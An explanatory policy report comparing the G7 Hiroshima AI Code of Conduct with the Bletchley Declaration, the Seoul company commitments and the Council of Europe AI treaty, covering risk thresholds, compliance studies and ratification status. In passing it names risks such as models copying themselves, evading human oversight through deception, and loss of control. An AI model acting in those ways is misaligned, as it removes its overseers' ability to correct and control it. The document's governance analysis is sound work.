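# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct compared with the Bletchley, Seoul, Council of Europe and UN instruments on AI

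## The Hiroshima Code of Conduct: its origin and its eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) is a list of eleven voluntary actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. G7 leaders published it on 30 October 2023. Two days later, governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, and in May 2024 AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) at a summit in South Korea. By September 2024 the UN General Assembly had passed its first resolutions on AI, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, had opened a treaty on AI (the Convention) for signature.

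The G7 is an informal group of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. The EU also takes part, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it with the members in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The group has no founding treaty and cannot make law. Its presidency rotates each year (Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026), and the country holding it hosts the meetings and steers the agenda. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly high-income countries, does much of the technical work. The OECD compares national policies and drafts standards, including the 2019 AI Principles on which the G7 built the Code.

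The Code is soft law, a written norm that governments expect companies or states to follow but that creates no legal duty. Of the texts above, only the Convention is a treaty. A state accepts a treaty's legal obligations by ratifying it after signing, and breaks international law if it later violates them. Soft law is quicker to make because it doesn't need national ratification; the G7 went from launch to finished Code in a little over five months. Soft law can also address companies directly, whereas a treaty binds states, which must then pass the duties on.

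The Code covers "advanced AI systems", which the G7 defines as the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code. This definition is nearly circular and includes no computing power figure or list of capabilities, so each organisation decides for itself whether its systems qualify. The Bletchley and Seoul texts use the term "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. The two terms cover mostly the same large models from the same companies, but the Code's is slightly wider because it could include a leading image generator that isn't general-purpose.

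### From the Hiroshima summit to the Comprehensive Policy Framework

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process at their summit in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and told their ministers to work out an international framework for advanced AI. That summer, an OECD report on generative AI, written for the G7, listed disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and security among the members' main concerns.

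Meanwhile the US government had approached companies directly, and on 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's learned numbers), and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research societal risks, and build AI that helps with society's greatest problems.

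All eight White House commitments reappear in the Code, some nearly word for word. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the Code as a way to make those commitments operate globally. The three actions with no counterpart among the commitments concern risk-management policies, technical standards and data.

Two of those three were already under discussion by 7 September, when the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) committed to writing a code and listed ten principles it might contain. The list changed over the next eight weeks. The first principle had covered safety measures before deployment, but the final version covers the whole life of a system. The principle on information sharing was expanded to include incident reporting. The ministers had also said they would keep considering copyright and data protection, and these became the eleventh action.

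On 30 October, in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed the Code, called on developers to commit to applying it, and looked ahead to the British summit at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November. They published the Code with a set of Guiding Principles that has the same eleven headings; the Code adds detail under each.

The last step came on 1 December 2023, when ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It consists of the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code, and joint projects, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation. The ministers extended the Guiding Principles to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and responsible use. The Code still addresses only developers.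 Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the Framework the first AI policy package that the G7's leaders agreed on and a promising signal of international alignment.

### Finding and reducing risks: actions 1, 2, 5 and 6

Under Action 1, the longest and most substantial of the eleven, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks at every stage, including before and during deployment. They should do this mainly through testing by their own staff and independent outsiders. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to see how it fails. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before release. Developers should also keep records of datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can trace how a problem arose, and keep their technical documentation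 up to date.

Seven kinds of risk deserve attention in this testing:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for instance where a system makes it easier for non-state actors to develop or obtain them
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including those that arise when a system uses tools, controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure
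- models that copy themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities through bias, discrimination or breaches of the law, including privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, disinformation among them
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction and does considerable damage to a whole city, field of activity or community

The first five risks follow a similar list in the White House commitments, with nuclear weapons added, and the last two are the G7's own. The list is unusually broad, covering both biological weapons and biased decisions, and sets no order of priority. Developers only "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate", which a company can do without reaching any particular level of safety. The G7 also noted that cyber capabilities have defensive uses and that a developer may have good reason to leave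 them in.

Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. The G7 encourages them to pay outsiders bounties or prizes for finding flaws, and to document reported incidents. Under Action 5, they should write, publish and regularly update policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and train their staff in them. The safety frameworks that companies later published, which set out their policies on severe risks from frontier models, fit this description, but so would a much less detailed document.

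Action 6 is about theft and leaks. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets any dangerous capabilities the model has and can remove its safeguards. Developers should therefore keep weights in a secure environment with limited access, assess cyber risks, run a process for fixing vulnerabilities and review their defences regularly. They should also have a programme to detect insider threats, as strong as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Because this standard depends on the company's own practice, a firm that protects its trade secrets poorly could meet it with a weak programme. And since the G7 wrote of "unsanctioned release", a company that chooses to publish its weights for anyone to download does not contravene action 6.

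### Telling others: actions 3 and 4

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should include details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks; the system's capabilities and the limits that matter for its proper use; an assessment of effects such as bias and loss of privacy; and the red-teaming results that bear on whether the system was fit to leave development. Deployers and users should be able to understand it. Leading developers already published similar documents, often called system cards or model cards. The Code sets no common format or deadline and does not define a "significant" release, so reports that satisfy action 3 can still be hard to compare.

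Action 4 covers what developers share with one another and with governments, academics and civil society. This includes evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should join or set up bodies that produce shared standards and tools. They should also give relevant information to the public and, "as appropriate", to public authorities, while protecting intellectual property. The Code does not specify whom a company should notify when it discovers a dangerous capability, how soon it should do so, or whether the discovery counts as an incident.

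### Content, data and the wider good: actions 7 to 11

Under Action 7, organisations should use watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content. The embedded data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. In Action 11, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, to keep systems from revealing confidential data, and to respect privacy and copyright. The wording of Action 11 is among the weakest in the Code, and its only firm provision is that organisations should comply with applicable law, which they must already do.

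The other three actions concern society and the wider AI field. Developers should prioritize research on societal, safety and security risks (action 8), build systems that help with the climate crisis, global health and education (action 9), and contribute to international technical standards (action 10). Almost any developer would probably satisfy action 9.

### What standing the Code has

In the Code's opening paragraphs, the G7 described it as "voluntary guidance" that organisations should follow in proportion to the risks. The word "must" appears once, in a reminder to states of their existing obligations under human rights law. The G7 also called the Code a "living document" and promised to review and update it as necessary.

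The Code lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way, which the ministers had said in September could mean laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. Without this clause the G7 would probably not have agreed on a text, because the EU was then finishing a binding AI Act while the US was relying on promises from companies. The Code is meant as a stopgap for organisations to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The G7 also promised to propose ways of monitoring what organisations do, and this led to the OECD's reporting framework of February 2025.

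One sentence in the preamble is much stronger in tone. It says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and calls such conduct "not acceptable". But the Code gives no test for when conduct is unacceptable. It does not define "substantial", or explain how the term relates to the "unreasonable" risks of action 1 and the "significant" ones of action 4. It also does not say who should judge, or whether a developer whose conduct is unacceptable should pause, add safeguards or withdraw the system. If a company found that its model gave a novice real help in obtaining a pathogen, added a filter and concluded that the remaining risk was no longer substantial, nothing in the Code would show that conclusion to be wrong.

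In October 2023 there was no agreed way to measure such capabilities, and a number chosen in five months might soon have become outdated. In its *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, nevertheless asked G7 leaders in June 2025 for enforceable law, clear red lines and a duty to terminate systems that escape human control.

It is also less clear who has accepted the Code than who accepted the White House commitments, where named companies agreed to a common text on a known day. The G7 wrote that organisations "may endorse" the Code but did not specify how, and companies responded by issuing statements. Inflection AI's, from October 2023, reproduces the eleven headings and adds "we support them all", but includes no timetable or account of what the company would change. In December the ministers welcomed the organisations that had made such statements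 and planned a website listing those that commit to the Code. By 2025 the emphasis had moved to reporting. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the reporting framework as a check on organisations that "voluntarily commit" to the Code. A published report is better evidence than a statement of support because it at least describes what the company does.

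### The text since 2023

The Code is meant to be a living document, but there is no sign that it has been revised. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) still presents the text of 30 October 2023, and CAIDP's timeline, which runs to March 2026, lists no revised version. The G7 revised the reporting framework instead.

Later G7 presidencies have continued to support the Process, but in less enthusiastic language. In June 2025, G7 leaders planned to "leverage the outcomes" of the Process to foster trust in AI, as part of a roadmap for getting businesses to adopt AI. That December, G7 ministers recognised the reporting framework's role in making providers accountable "through voluntary actions" and asked the OECD to help readers understand the reports (G7, 2025). In May 2026, the ministers acknowledged the Process and commended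 the revised framework, but did not mention any revision of the Code (G7, 2026). Both ministerial declarations refer to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI instead of the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI of 2023.

The G7 returned to AI safety in the autumn. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, the French chair's statement after a ministers' meeting on 20 October 2026 took the Hiroshima Process as a foundation and discussed what providers of "frontier AI models" can do at every stage of development, before and during deployment. This closely matches the wording of action 1, but uses the Bletchley and Seoul term. The statement also covered unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, a risk the Code addresses only through self-replication. It called for a coordinated G7 approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, which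 action 4 had left loosely defined three years earlier.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it that day. Canada and France were the only G7 countries among them, so it is not a G7 text. The signatories credited the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Commitments with laying groundwork, and spoke of an urgent need for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, the subjects of actions 3, 4 and 5.

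## The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul company commitments

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 published the Code. The UK government (2023) announced on the opening day that 28 countries and the EU had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. All seven G7 members were among them, along with China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Far more governments therefore support the Declaration than the Code, but the Declaration contains much less.

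The main achievement of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) was that governments agreed the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because a model does not act as people intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their idea of frontier AI was slightly broader than the one companies later adopted, and included specialised systems with dangerous capabilities as well as general-purpose models.

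The Bletchley Declaration says frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". It also encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. It does not specify any tests or say what result would be too dangerous. The governments set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies that "may differ". They promised to support a research network and to meet again in 2024, but took on no legal duties.

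The Declaration comes closest to the Code when it remarks that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" is relevant "where appropriate". It does not mention the Hiroshima Process, probably because China and other countries outside the G7 had no reason to endorse a text they had not helped to write.

### The eight Seoul commitments

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries (the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The text, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supports putting the Code into operation and "notes" the Seoul Commitments, which companies made the same day.

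Sixteen companies made those promises at first. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlighted Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. G42, another signatory, is also Emirati. The American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, never signed, but in December 2024 they joined a Chinese industry pledge to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards.

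The companies' most concrete promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full the eight numbered commitments, which describe what the companies should do and what they should explain.

Under commitment I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what each model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Under commitment II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It can define them by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. The company also explains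 how it chose the thresholds and gives examples of intolerable situations.

OpenAI's framework, for example, sets one threshold at models that give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a higher threshold, which includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, it also requires safeguards during development.

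Under Commitment III, the company explains how it will find and apply those safeguards, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights, to keep risk within the thresholds. Commitment IV applies when a model reaches a threshold. The company then continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

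The last four commitments concern how the company carries this out. It agrees to keep improving its methods and contribute to international standards (V), and to assign roles and resources (VI). It also agrees to report publicly on implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit (VII). It agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance (VIII), so a company that involves no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so.

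The commitments give a role to "home governments", which the companies define as the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Home governments may evaluate models, advise on thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish. Thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which the home government is a party. But the text gives home governments no power to reject a threshold or block a release, and it guarantees no role for the governments of other countries where people use the model. Since most signatories are American, the US government has the largest role.

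### Seoul and the Code line by line

Before the numbered commitments, the companies affirmed eight "current best practices". All eight have counterparts in the Code, and their order matches that of the 2023 White House commitments. When the UK government announced the Seoul text, it said the text builds on earlier commitments, including the Code and the White House commitments.

| Seoul Commitments | Code | Main difference |
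|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Action 1 | Seoul is about "severe and novel threats"; the Code also covers bias and breaches of privacy |
| Work towards information sharing | Action 4 | The Code lists what to share and with whom |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Action 6 | The Code compares insider-threat protection to that for trade secrets |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Action 2 | The Code also covers monitoring after release |
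| Help users recognise AI-generated content | Action 7 | Seoul mentions only audio and visual content |
| Report capabilities, limits and proper uses | Action 3 | The Code adds evaluation and red-teaming results |
| Research societal risks | Action 8 | The Code adds safety and security research |
| Help with the world's greatest challenges | Action 9 | Almost none |
| I: assess risks at every stage | Action 1 | Seoul says more about weighing safeguards and outside evaluations |
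| II: set thresholds | None | New in Seoul |
| III: keep risks within thresholds | Action 1, in part | The Code calls for mitigation but sets no level to reach |
| IV: stop if risks stay too high | None | The Code calls some conduct "not acceptable" but doesn't tell developers to stop |
| V: improve methods and support standards | Actions 8 and 10, in part | Seoul ties the work to thresholds |
| VI: assign roles and resources | Action 5 | Similar |
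| VII: report on implementation | Actions 3 to 5, in part | Seoul covers how a company follows its own framework |
| VIII: explain outsiders' role | None | The Code calls for outside testing but not for this explanation |
| None | Action 11 | Seoul has nothing on personal data or intellectual property |

A company that already followed the Code would therefore have needed to change little to meet the eight best practices. The main additions are thresholds and the promise to stop. Suppose a model could help a novice obtain a pathogen, and its developer adds a filter. Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer should already have published its definition of "intolerable", so that outsiders can check its decision to go ahead against that definition. The developer still chooses the threshold and judges whether the filter is good enough.

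The Code is better on discrimination, privacy and copyright than the Seoul commitments, which focus on severe risks. The commitments include only one best practice on societal risks, a promise to do research.

### Did the companies publish their frameworks?

Because the companies promised a particular document by a particular date, outsiders could easily check whether they had delivered it. Many had not. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for accountability in the AI industry, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet every part of the promise. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities:

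- Published: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- Not published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.
- Partial: IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) likewise counted eight of the twenty signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies. The only later update, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers seven of the twenty, with evidence up to 3 June. It found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework. Mistral has signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give regulators a framework, so it may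 have an unpublished one.

The companies promised to publish a framework and made no exception for those that no longer build frontier models, the only models the commitments cover. Some of the eight could argue that they have stopped building them, which would be a fair reason for a short framework.

The published frameworks also leave out some of what the companies promised. Of the twelve, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Cohere's framework has none of the three. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories had therefore published a capability threshold, although the Seoul text also accepts other kinds of threshold.

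*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. The scale is demanding because the older industries had decades to develop their methods. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by copying their competitors. The researchers also found that phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

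There is some evidence that thresholds affect what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. It applied commitment III by strengthening the security of the model's weights and the defences against misuse, and still released the model.

### Evidence from the White House commitments

The eight best practices are harder to check because the companies attached no document or deadline to them. The closest evidence comes from a study of the White House commitments, which cover the same subjects. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the original wording of those commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what each of 16 companies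 had itself made public by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for each indicator its documents confirmed and zero for the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

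A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and some of the eleven do little or no model development. The scores can also overstate compliance, because a yes-or-no indicator gives the same point to a thorough programme and a barely adequate one.

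The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because no one has measured what the companies would have done without them. OpenAI may have scored well because it already worked this way. The study does establish how much an outsider can verify, which was about half for the average company. This matters for the Code too, because its actions address the same topics in similarly loose language. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role and allow public verification. The promise to publish a framework came closer to this than anything in the White House text.

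### Changing the promise to stop

Companies argued from the start that they must be free to revise their methods. When they signed in Seoul, OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", and Microsoft's Brad Smith said that frameworks must keep pace with science and society's expectations. This is reasonable, because a test that is difficult for models one year may be trivial the next, and a fixed threshold may measure the wrong thing. The Seoul text lets a company change its approach to any of the eight commitments, given "the evolving state of the science", if it explains the change publicly.

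The most important revisions so far have concerned the promise to stop development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it adjust requirements in response to what competitors do.

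Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open weights. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it does not explain a missing framework, since Meta published one while releasing open models.

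Whether these revisions break the Seoul Commitments depends on how one reads the clause about changing approaches. On a broad reading, it covers all eight commitments, so a company that publishes its reasons has kept its promise. But the clause justifies flexibility by the state of the science, which does not include competition, and Commitment IV makes no exception for the behaviour of rivals. The narrower reading seems better, because a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and if every company may continue as long as others do, none has to stop first.

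Frequent revision also makes the companies' commitments harder to assess. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 has since followed. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but developers can still rewrite their frameworks.

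### The shared thresholds that governments did not set

Governments had planned to set thresholds of their own. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself without permission. China took part in the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign the statement.

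The first full *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, came out in January 2025, on time for the Seoul programme. The closing statement of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. It noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits but set neither the thresholds nor a new date for them. China and India signed the statement, but the UK and the US did not.

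At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments moved further from the subject, concentrating on access to AI, skills and economic development. Their declaration contained no thresholds either. Companies made new voluntary commitments, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

Each company has therefore continued to set its own thresholds, even for the biological risks that ministers singled out, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. G42's threshold refers to a person with only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft's "high" level includes meaningful help for someone with a scientific or technical education, and its "critical"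 level includes making a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop.

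## The Council of Europe convention and the United Nations resolutions

Unlike the Code and the Seoul Commitments, the Convention and the UN resolutions address governments, which then decide what to require of companies. The Convention, the only treaty among these texts, has not yet entered into force.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and includes countries such as the UK, Turkey and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that enforces it. Its AI treaty is likewise based on people's rights rather than on what models can do.

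### How states negotiated the Convention

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers began the work in 2019 by asking for a feasibility study. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the study compared an ordinary convention, which sets detailed duties, with a framework convention, which sets broad principles and lets each state decide how to apply them. The study gave several reasons for choosing a framework: detailed rules might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would more readily join a looser text.

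The 46 member states and the EU negotiated the convention with 11 other countries: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the US and Uruguay. The explanatory report published with the treaty records that the negotiators took the Code into account and drew on the Bletchley Declaration (Council of Europe, 2024). Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, but the informal meetings in which states settled their differences were confidential. Civil society groups complained that the US had shut them out of the drafting and that its involvement had diluted the safeguards. Stoyanova points out that any one state's influence is hard to document because governments' positions remain secret.

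The first two published drafts, from June 2022 and early 2023, applied to AI activities "regardless of whether" a public or private actor undertook them. They also gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. Neither feature appears in the July 2023 draft or any later version. The Committee of Ministers adopted the final text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

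### What a party must do

The Council of Europe's Convention (2024) uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would include a simple statistical model that scores loan applications, whereas the Code covers only the most advanced systems. The Convention applies wherever such a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

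Each party to the convention must protect human rights and democratic processes and put seven principles into practice: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. For most of these, the party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws are good enough need not pass new ones.

The Convention goes furthest beyond the Code on remedies, which the Code leaves out. Suppose a welfare office stops a claimant's payments because an AI system flagged possible fraud. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must have measures to ensure that relevant information about it is documented and shared with authorised bodies and, where appropriate, the claimant. The claimant should learn enough to contest the decision and be able to complain to a competent authority. But each government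 decides what counts as a "significant" effect, so two parties could treat the same system differently. Parties must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI rather than a human.

Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should fit the severity and probability of the harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they should require tests before first use and after significant changes. These requirements resemble action 1 of the Code, except that a government must ensure they are met. Each party must also assess whether any uses call for a moratorium or ban, though it judges for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights.

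Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home. The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the treaty, consider amendments and help to settle disputes. Each party reports to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has dealt with public authorities and private companies. The Conference cannot fine anyone, and individuals cannot bring complaints to it.

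### Security, defence and research

The Convention does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whether a state agency or a company carries them out, but those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions. The Convention does cover ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when their intended use is unrelated to national security.

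The treaty also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, once a developer releases a system, its design and development should also comply. The exemption therefore matters most for models that never reach the public, and it is unclear whether a company that uses a powerful model only internally has made it "available for use". The Code has no such gap, because its first action covers development as well as deployment.

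### The choice on private companies

Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, including most of what frontier developers do. For this activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend the declaration at any time.

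*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, reproduces the three declarations that parties and signatories had made on this point by October 2026. The EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and will do so through its AI Act, which already binds them. Norway made the same choice without naming a law. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any. The US, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, has made no declaration but could still make one if it ratifies.

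Ukraine's option gives a government wide discretion. According to the explanatory report, the duty to address risks from private actors is binding but does not necessarily require legislation, and "voluntary measures" can be enough. A government could perhaps point to its companies' support for the Code or to the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. The drafters said they expected governments' approaches under this option to develop over time. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, since a party that applies the treaty's principles to companies also has wide discretion over how to do so.

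### Signed by many, ratified by one

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to the convention when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members outside the EU, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the US and Uruguay. The EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy, so the whole G7 has signed, either directly or through the EU. Six of the 11 non-member countries that helped negotiate the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

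Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe convention. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would count towards the five but not the three. Once both conditions are met, the Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Dutch register still listed only one ratification on 23 October 2026. Even if four more had arrived the next day, the Convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

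Some websites nevertheless report that the convention is already in force. In August 2025, Werner (2024) added an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* saying that the UK, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. But according to the register, the UK and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

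### Is the Convention worth having?

Critics of the convention focus on how it covers companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the text but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but argues that general wording does not have to mean weak obligations. The treaty has no list of high-risk systems like the one in the EU's AI Act, but parties must keep AI consistent with human rights law, which already obliges them to protect people from private actors as well as from the state.

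Stoyanova also expects the Convention's principles to influence how courts interpret human rights. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it decides cases, so the Convention could affect its rulings even though the Convention has no court of its own. People in the US, Canada or Japan could not benefit in this way because those countries are not under the court's jurisdiction.

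The Convention is likely to have the least effect on companies in countries without a law like the EU's AI Act, where a change would matter most. It could add a lot there, but those countries' governments are free to choose voluntary measures. In the EU, companies already have duties under the Act, and ratification adds little to them. The case for the treaty is stronger in the public sector, where parties have no such choice and officials use AI to make decisions about welfare, policing and asylum.

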